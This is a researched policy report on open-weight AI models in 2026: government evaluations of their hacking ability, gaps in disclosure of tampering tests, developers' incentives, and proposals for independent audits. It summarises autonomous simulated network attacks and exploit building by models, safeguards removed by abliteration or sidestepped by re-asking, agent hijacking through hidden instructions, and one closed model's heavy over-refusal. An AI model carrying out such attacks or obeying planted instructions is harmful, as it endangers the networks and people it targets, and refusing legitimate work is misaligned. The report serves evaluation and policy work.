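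The institute also tested the models in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order on about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on average and stalled around step 11. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model that had been behind the frontier.

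The gap then follows from the release dates:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 131 days, or 4.3 months |
| Simulated network | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 204 days, or 6.7 months |

This rounds to the institute's range of four to seven months. In internal tests, it had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It published little about those tests, so outsiders can check the current figure better than they can check how much the gap has narrowed.

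Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, read the larger gap on the network as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. UK AISI was more cautious, because it had tested models on fewer networks than narrow tasks and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job.

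The open models were much cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, so that comparison overstates its savings. But on narrow tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI had found a far smaller saving because it compared V4 Pro with a small, cheap American model instead of a former flagship. An attacker who can make dozens of attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus may not need the better model.

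The institute listed several limits. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute hadn't tried hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it had probably underestimated them slightly. The results apply only to hacking.

This measure of the gap is also backward-looking. It shows that in June an open model had reached the closed frontier of February or the previous November, but not when open models will catch up with the closed frontier of June. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that UK AISI had ever recorded, and the institute said it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would repeat them.

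### Kimi K3

The next release was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which became available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, this time before the weights were public. Moonshot released them anyway, as TechInformed confirmed in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

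On ExploitBench, the models tried to build exploits for 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. That one success shows that Kimi K3 can break into a small, badly defended network by itself once somebody has given it a foothold, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But with 2.8 trillion parameters, it is far too large to run on an ordinary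 computer.

UK AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 the same way as GLM-5.2 once its weights were released. The joint assessment covers the simulated network but has no results from the 70 narrow tasks and does not give the gap in months. Kimi K3's combined hacking score depends on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The institutes updated the assessment on 12 August and still called it preliminary.

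The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* linked the results to an accusation by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had "distilled" Anthropic's technology, meaning it had trained a model on the answers of Anthropic's models. Weak exploit scores are consistent with distillation, but they would also be likely if the developer had less computing power or less practice in the field.

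### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collects its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. They don't match the institutes' figures well at first sight.

| Source and date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average over open models | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | about 8 months |
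| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subject areas | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparisons cover the same model and skills. CAISI and UK AISI used different hacking tests, and both matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. CAISI's eight-month figure is for a different model and a wider range of skills. Epoch AI's general figures are averages over a period and use another mix of benchmarks. CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones instead of open models with closed ones, but this made little difference in 2026 because the best open models were Chinese.

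The choice of tests can change the estimated lag more than the choice of tester does. For the same V4 Pro, DeepSeek estimated a lag of two months and CAISI estimated eight. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used external data and found a lag of four to eight months, a range that includes most of the estimates in the table.

Measuring the lag in months can also be misleading. Epoch AI put the lag at four months in May 2026, which corresponded to 8 points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. When closed models improve in jumps, an open model can be only a few months behind but much less capable. The lag in months matters most to a bank that needs to fix its systems before criminals get a given skill. An official who wants to know what criminals could do with an open model today needs to know the model's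 abilities more than its lag.

### No tampering tests

These evaluations show what the models could do as their developers released them. CAISI states that it did not test any model with its built-in safeguards removed, and it calls its misuse results a lower bound. The DeepSeek report describes tests of jailbreaks, which change the prompt but not the weights. UK AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again.

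Removing the refusals would probably have changed little for hacking, because the models seldom refused anyway. Extra training in hacking might have changed more. OpenAI had little success when it tried to add hacking skills to gpt-oss, but that was in 2025, with a weaker model.

The bigger omission is in biology. Neither institute published an estimate of how much a tampered DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM model could help somebody make a biological weapon, although OpenAI had done so for gpt-oss and UK AISI had relevant experience from *Deep Ignorance*. The institutes may have kept such results secret to avoid helping attackers. CAISI did measure how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but its report says the test didn't assess accuracy, so a confident but useless answer would count against the model as much as a dangerous one.

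### What each institute stands to gain or lose

CAISI's parent department promotes American business, and the department's leaders use CAISI's findings for that purpose. In July 2026 Lutnick cited the Kimi K3 assessment as proof of American leadership. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, backed him and said that the panic over Kimi had to stop and that America would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules. The assessment measured hacking skill and did not cover regulation. It also found that an open model could now complete a network attack by itself, though neither man's argument relied on that finding.

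CAISI also depends on American developers for access to closed models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the priorities of Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, and made new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A harsh report on a Chinese open model does not risk that access and pleases CAISI's superiors, so these reports are a poor test of its independence.

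Political control over publication is a more direct problem. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing and praised CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report in July, nine days after finishing it, so any pause was short or had exceptions.

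In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda. The 2025 reports include those results, but the reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not. Khanna also noted that Collin Burns had lost the post of director after four days in April, and that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. Directors who can expect to leave so soon are in a weak position to insist on publishing unwelcome results.

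UK AISI has less at stake in a contest between America and China. Its remit is security, and Britain has few frontier developers to protect (Google DeepMind is in London but belongs to an American company). But it does have commercial interests. On the day the institute was renamed, the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the economy, and the institute still relies on companies like Anthropic for early access to models. Warnings about open models are in those companies' interest. But the institute opened its study with the benefits of open weights and reported that the open models were far cheaper, which favors Anthropic's competitors.

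Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also finds UK AISI more effective than CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in their recent models and none that CAISI found. UK AISI also seems to have more influence in government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. That closeness helps the institute's warnings reach ministers, but it could make the institute reluctant to embarrass them.

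CAISI's published methods give its findings some protection from its department's influence. It discloses its formula, its token budgets, most of its benchmarks and the scores behind its conclusions, so readers can see that V4 Pro did well in mathematics even if Lutnick doesn't mention it. UK AISI's agreement with CAISI on GLM-5.2 is stronger support for CAISI's findings on that model, because the British testers used their own tasks and had no American industry to promote. CAISI's estimate of an overall lag of six to eight months has no such independent confirmation and depends partly on private tests that only CAISI can run.

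## October 2025 to May 2026: what developers of open models test and disclose

CAISI and UK AISI published no tampering evaluations of the Chinese models, so the developers' own documents are the main place to look for them. Two reviews searched such documents. The first, from October 2025, found a tampering evaluation for only one of ten popular language model families, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The second, published by the research institute RAND in May 2026, checked 37 families for four evaluation approaches and found all four for one family. Companies may test more than they publish. But they mostly release weights to sell something else, win users or serve national policy, and none of those aims gives them much incentive to protect third parties.

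### Ten popular model families

Casper and colleagues published the first review in a journal in March 2026, as part of their paper on unsolved problems in open-model safety. They chose the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, and reviewed the most downloaded model from each: Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE Deep, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and an academic model called LLaDA-8B. Meta and Mistral are missing. Meta's absence is surprising because it released Llama 4 in April 2025 and, by the figures in *The ATOM Report*, only Qwen has more downloads than Llama.

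Casper and colleagues searched each model's technical report or model card for five kinds of safeguard:

- safety-related data curation, such as removing dangerous material before training
- tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a finished model hard to retrain for harm
- tampering evaluations, which can go beyond fine-tuning to deleting some of the weights or merging two models
- staged release, in which a few people get access first, or the developer publishes part of the model and keeps the rest on its own server
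- provenance tools, such as marks in the weights, statistical tests of whether one model descends from another, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model

The documents for six of the ten model families covered data curation. IBM's had a section on it, those from OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft had a paragraph each, and those from Alibaba and Google had one to three sentences. This count is generous, because some of these passages describe safety training late in development rather than filtering of the initial data, which has a better record of resisting tampering. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was the only tampering evaluation. None of the ten documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance tools.

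The survey also covered six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The documents for two of them, FLUX and Alibaba's Wan, included a few sentences on data curation. The documents for all six did not otherwise mention the five safeguards. These omissions concern an existing harm, since modified open image models are the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

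### What silence can mean

Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing, and that they didn't intend the survey as a scorecard. They left out separate filters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard, because anyone running the model can switch them off. They offer three explanations for the gaps: developers don't use the techniques, they use them without saying so, or the techniques don't work well enough yet.

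The third explanation fits tamper-resistant training best. Fine-tuning still quickly defeats defences applied to a finished model, and Casper and colleagues report that the sturdier defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Developers therefore have little reason to use such defences or advertise them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), a comparison of companies, states that gpt-oss has no tamper-resistant safeguards, so OpenAI probably doesn't mention such training because it didn't use any.

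Tampering evaluations have no standard method. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a field in which studies choose different attacks, assumed attackers and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. This is a weak excuse for not running the evaluations, though, because a rough test costs little. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The company that trained DeepSeek-R1 could afford many such tests. It might have run one and kept the result private, either to avoid helping attackers or because the result was embarrassing, but the documents don't show whether it did. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which offers software for such tests, had already found no public sign that leading open-weight developers evaluated safety rigorously.

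RAND's review covered more models over a longer period. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing evaluation practices were largely built for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four approaches designed for open weights and check current practice against them. Of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one fulfilled all four and most fulfilled none. The two reviews aren't fully independent, since Casper worked on both. Still, the larger sample makes it unlikely that disclosures for the ten popular families were unusually sparse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites both reviews to support its statement that testing under malicious fine-tuning is uncommon.

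Counting disclosures makes a developer that publishes a weak tampering evaluation look better than one that runs a thorough evaluation and doesn't publish it. Casper and colleagues didn't judge the substance of the disclosures they found. Publishing no evaluation is also reasonable for some models, though it is harder to excuse for DeepSeek-R1. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier, and spending millions to test whether a model small enough to run on a phone can help design a virus would be wasteful.

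### Did later releases do better?

Z.ai has improved in one respect. The survey found nothing about GLM-4.5 in any of the five categories, but in August 2026 the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing the danger of misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, more users then got access through an API, and Z.ai published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a disinterested judge, but the claim is specific enough for others to refute.

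Despite the delay, GLM-5.3's safeguards could still be weakened after release. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, weakened the model's refusals by abliteration, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. GLM-5.3 also built complete exploits for flaws in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic benefits commercially when people worry about open models, but others can check its published numbers by downloading the same weights. Under the framework that Z.ai helped to write, evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning is a necessary step before an open release.

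Other releases of 2026 did poorly in outside tests of their default behaviour. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the test tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. In December the security start-up Gray Swan published results on how often hidden instructions hijack AI agents. Within 15 attacks, they hijacked Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and the best closed model 2.3% of the time, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia also worked with Gray Swan to build a separate set of safety benchmarks.

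### Why companies give models away

Researchers used to share their models as a matter of course. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was shared before anyone thought of closing models for profit. Sharing was easy when models were cheap to train, but a leading model now costs a great deal, and its developer earns nothing from people who run a free copy. Providers of closed models took 96% of the model revenue on the marketplace OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

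Most companies that publish weights expect to earn their money elsewhere. The Japanese site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises RedMonk's analysis, describes the main ways they do this. Nvidia releases Nemotron to help sell hardware, and IBM uses Granite to sell consulting and software. Alibaba and Google use their models to draw customers to their clouds. Google and Meta can also pay for model development with advertising revenue.

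Open weights can also hurt rivals that sell closed models. Once a developer publishes a model, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller hosts such as Together AI can all offer it, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes how their competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. A closed rival must then charge less or offer a clearly better model. Cheap models help Nvidia, because people who use more AI need more chips, but hurt Anthropic, whose main product is the model. A company's interests may suggest that it wants to hurt rivals, but proving that this motive drove a particular release is harder.

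The companies prefer to talk about principle, and some have changed course. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that closed systems controlling what everybody reads were a greater short-term danger than any imagined catastrophe from open ones, in a passage quoted by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Yet Meta never published the weights of its large Behemoth model and kept the later Muse Spark closed. OpenAI moved toward openness by releasing the weights of gpt-oss.

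A good open model can quickly make a new company known. Mistral is the clearest example. Its early models Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B gave Europe the lead in open-model downloads after ChatGPT appeared. But that kind of reputation fades fast. *The ATOM Report* counts new models built on existing ones, and Europe's share of those fell from a peak of 58% to 4% in February 2026, when Qwen alone had 69%. Download counts are a rough guide, because automated systems inflate them and a large company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of people.

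Chinese developers also have a national purpose. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), told staff in a 2026 memo that AI should serve national strategic aims and that the company wouldn't chase short-term income from applications for two years. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* notes that Tang started the company with state backing and that it was planning a $4 billion share sale, so it could afford to wait. According to @IT, China treats open weights as a means to AI leadership by 2030 and supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts saw a possible regulatory shift as models like GLM-5.2 approached the frontier, and Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign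 access to some of the best open models.

Commercial pressure is already making releases less open. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to K2. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. RedMonk also finds that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that the reasons are shifting from safety reviews to business. A period of API-only access gives a company time to run safety tests, but also to sell the model without competition from other hosts, so outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more for GLM-5.3.

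### Why these motives pay little for safeguards

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a tampering evaluation and the filtering it leads to cost a developer $2 million and cut the chance of an attack that would do $1 billion of damage by one percentage point. The expected saving to society is $10 million, well above the cost. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost reputation, its own expected saving is $500,000, and doing the work leaves it $1.5 million worse off. Its share of the blame may be smaller still if somebody else modified the model before the attack.

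Other motives don't much change a developer's incentive to test. An attack planned with Nvidia's Nemotron models wouldn't affect the performance of the chips Nvidia sells. A developer seeking market share loses users while it tests, particularly if a rival releases first. Casper and colleagues say private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. Özcan and colleagues warn that one serious misuse could end openness altogether. That ought to worry every open developer, but each would carry the whole burden of preventing it and share the benefit with all its competitors.

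Customers will, however, choose a product partly for the safeguards that protect them. A business that hosts its own model wants it to resist hijacking and behave sensibly by default, and may also want a filter. These incentives could explain why Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia all published filters while their model documents contained nothing on tampering, but so could the immaturity of techniques for preventing it.

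OpenAI's thorough testing of gpt-oss looks like an exception, and the company's position was unusual. It had a published risk policy to apply and closed products whose reputation would have suffered if gpt-oss had caused a disaster. It also didn't depend on gpt-oss for income, so a delay cost it relatively little. The testing doesn't seem to have put users off. *The ATOM Report* compares large models' downloads with those of similarly sized models, and gpt-oss-120b was one of two with roughly 17 to 20 times the expected number. OpenAI's fame probably explains much of that.

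### What hosting platforms can do

If developers have weak reasons to act, the platforms that distribute their models are an obvious alternative. Hugging Face can delete a model, but it must first find the model, which is easy only when the makers advertise their modification with a label such as "abliterated".

To catch a dangerous model with a harmless-sounding name, a platform would have to test it or trace which models it was built from. Tracing every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive in a day. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules. Hugging Face also has an interest in hosting as many models as possible, and it signed an industry letter against restricting open models in July 2026.

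The copies that survive a deletion matter most when the model is small, because anyone can keep a small model on a laptop and pass it on. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*. Casper (2025) says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that people who make abusive images of children favour open models because the software works offline, where there is little chance of moderation. Kimi K3, by contrast, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight top-end processors. Far fewer people will have kept a working copy, so removing a model of that size from the main platforms could be a real obstacle for everyone except well-funded groups.

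Companies that host models for customers have more control because they can screen requests and close accounts, but users can avoid this by moving to a less careful host.

### More eyes, and the limits of repair

Developers of open models reply that secrecy is the greater danger. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter that Hugging Face signed, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while open ones let a broad community find weaknesses, build safeguards and improve them. Tang similarly argues that real security comes from participation and oversight instead of technical barriers.

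The claim that open weights allow more outside scrutiny is well supported. Anthropic could abliterate GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai, while no outsider could do the same to Claude. Testers can also use the same tools as attackers, which makes their results more realistic. But Casper and colleagues found that several major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take action against good-faith safety researchers, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

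Faster repair is a weaker claim, and the letter's comparison with open-source software holds only for some faults. People who run a web server want fixes for its security holes and install them. Users of a model that follows hidden instructions in emails will do the same, because they are the victims. But if the fault is that a model will help with a biological weapon, someone who wants that help will refuse to install the corrected version.

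## Early 2026: proposals for dividing the work and paying for independent checks

If developers gain little by protecting third parties, somebody else has to check their work or change their incentives. Several proposals for doing so appeared between January 2025 and July 2026. Most would not leave a developer as the only judge of its own tests, but they differ on who may stop a release and what should happen when nobody has good evidence either way. None tested a new way of paying auditors. Four economists had tested one in 2009 and 2010 at factories in India, where auditors filed far fewer false reports once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

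### Who sets the limit

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), posted as a research paper in February 2026, sorts everyone involved into three groups. Builders are the developers, plus the investors, platforms and open-source communities that fund or spread their models. Evaluators are safety institutes, outside specialists and international bodies, who define the risks, set thresholds and test models. Enforcers are governments and security agencies, who turn the thresholds into rules and prepare society for failures.

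Safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds, because formal international standards take too long to write. Developers could still publish most models. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people might use it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could experiment without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for open release under any conditions.

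They compare two models from 2025 to show why developers need a common threshold. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose because Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed anyway and general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons. But no shared rule required either company to justify its choice.

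Setting the threshold would be hard even for a well-run institute. Özcan and colleagues describe two reports on biological risk, from the US National Academies and RAND. Both found that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. The National Academies focused on specialised design tools and saw less urgency, while RAND looked at language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. An institute could reasonably choose a different threshold depending on which report it read. CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American models, which raises doubts about its independence. Restricted downloads protect the public only as long as no approved researcher leaks the file.

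### Who writes the tests

A threshold needs a test that shows whether a model has crossed it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin School, considers four arrangements for writing such tests. A government institute can write the test itself, write it with hired experts, or pay an outside group to write it independently, or the AI company can write it.

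The paper lists eight criteria for choosing between them, though its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: what expertise the subject requires, whether the test's developers need secret information, how urgent the test is, and whether the developers have good reasons to want the harm prevented. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily a public body could verify that the test works.

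Officials would use these criteria to identify who can write a test, then choose among those candidates by speed and independence. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, officials would mainly need to consider whether a public body would notice a faulty test. Thurnherr and colleagues would choose a government institute to write a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may require classified information. They would fund several outside groups to study whether a model helps people with unclassified biology, and perhaps make companies write tests too.

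Whoever writes the test for an open release needs enough access to fine-tune the model. Under these criteria, OpenAI was capable of writing the gpt-oss tests but was not independent, so it matters a lot whether outsiders could verify them. METR could check the design, but OpenAI kept the tampered models private.

Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that a public body could negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators. They want many evaluators, partly because a government might cut its institute's budget. But their framework covers only the writing of tests, not who should decide whether to release a model after a bad result.

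### How deep an audit goes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders check a company as a whole, including its unreleased models, security and decision-making. Auditors would see confidential information and compare the company's claims and practices with agreed standards. Because audits vary so much in depth, each report would state which of four levels of assurance the audit provides.

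| Level | Length | What auditors use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | weeks to a few months | API access, some internal documents, the company's word | practices that differ from the documents, anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | months | samples of training and test logs, staff interviews, some of the model's internals | problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
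| 3: high | several years | full access to models, data and decisions | deception that compromises the monitoring itself | several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | continuous | tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | entirely new ways of cheating | several million dollars a year |

They call the cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend level 1 for every company near the frontier and level 2 soon for the leaders, and they don't think level 3 or 4 is feasible yet.

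Their conditions for independence come largely from financial auditing. A lead auditor shouldn't own shares in the company. The audit firm shouldn't depend heavily on any one client and should keep audits strictly separate from consulting. Staff should wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. The fee can't depend on the result, and at level 3 it can't come from the audited company. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as possible funding sources. They don't choose among these, but they wanted progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The paper's contributors include people from METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

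In the EU, a regulator couldn't simply order the deepest audit for every model. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that EU law requires a measure to be proportionate. It must serve its purpose, no equally effective alternative can be less restrictive, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. They point out that regulators have little guidance on how to apply this to AI tests. A million-dollar audit might be easy to defend for a model that rivals the best closed ones but impossible for one that summarises emails on a phone.

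### Auditing a model that anyone can download

Brundage and colleagues wrote their framework for closed models and say only part of it applies to open-weight models. They define a frontier model as one whose performance is at most a year behind the best. CAISI and UK AISI put the leading open models four to eight months behind, so those models would qualify on performance alone.

Outsiders who have the weights still can't see the company's records of computing power, the results it kept private, or the notes from the meeting where it approved the release. An audit before release could therefore be valuable, because it could establish whether the company ran the tampering evaluation it describes and whether it left out an alarming result.

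Other parts of the framework fit open-weight models badly. From level 2 upward, auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. With open weights, they could compare hashes to confirm this for the original file, but not for versions that other people have modified. Brundage and colleagues also want a certificate to lapse when somebody materially changes a model or its safeguards. Any user can change an open model on the day it comes out, and people could keep using the file after the certificate lapsed. For an open release, auditors would therefore have to base their conclusion mainly on a tampering evaluation.

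People who test public weights may also want legal protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for auditors who act in good faith, and a safe harbour proposal in October 2026 included the same idea.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how payment arrangements affect auditors. They cite a rare exception, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

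Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The scheme already had safeguards. Auditors needed certification and could lose it for false reports, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and control plants that reported a price paid an average of about 24,000 per audit, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

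The economists worked with the regulator to try something different at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
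- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The economists call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter got 35,000, and the remaining quarter got 40,000.

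Back-checks at the plants under the old rules showed that auditors' reports were often wrong. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Auditors tended to report figures just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

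The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't be the only reason, because some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules.

The plants under the new rules responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few extremely high readings under the old rules inflated the average effect, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the extremes.

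The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they hadn't assigned it at random. Back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran for longer. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

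### From factories to AI models

Gujarat already accredited auditors, limited each team's workload and required auditors to rotate. Some of these rules resemble the protections that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI, but they didn't prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their own auditors. AI evaluators probably don't invent results the way some of Gujarat's auditors did. Pressure to please the developer is more likely to lead them to narrow a test, soften a summary or try less hard to find the worst case. Separating the evaluator's income from the developer's approval should reduce that pressure too.

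Back-checks could work especially well for open models because published weights don't change and a second team can download them. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest inspectors can get different readings. But a factory can clean up within months of a bad report, whereas a developer can't take back published weights. To prevent harm, a back-check would have to happen before release, when the second team would also need to be given access.

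The danger of an AI model is also harder to measure than smoke. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and back-checkers used the same standard procedures. Nobody has an equivalent limit for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI didn't disclose its own thresholds even to METR. If two AI evaluators agree, they may both have missed an ability that a better attack would reveal. A bonus for agreement could also discourage an evaluator from trying an unusual attack.

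Accurate reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits had at least one utility disconnected. UK AISI and CAISI have no comparable power over developers, so better reports about AI might have less effect unless customers, insurers or lawmakers respond to them.

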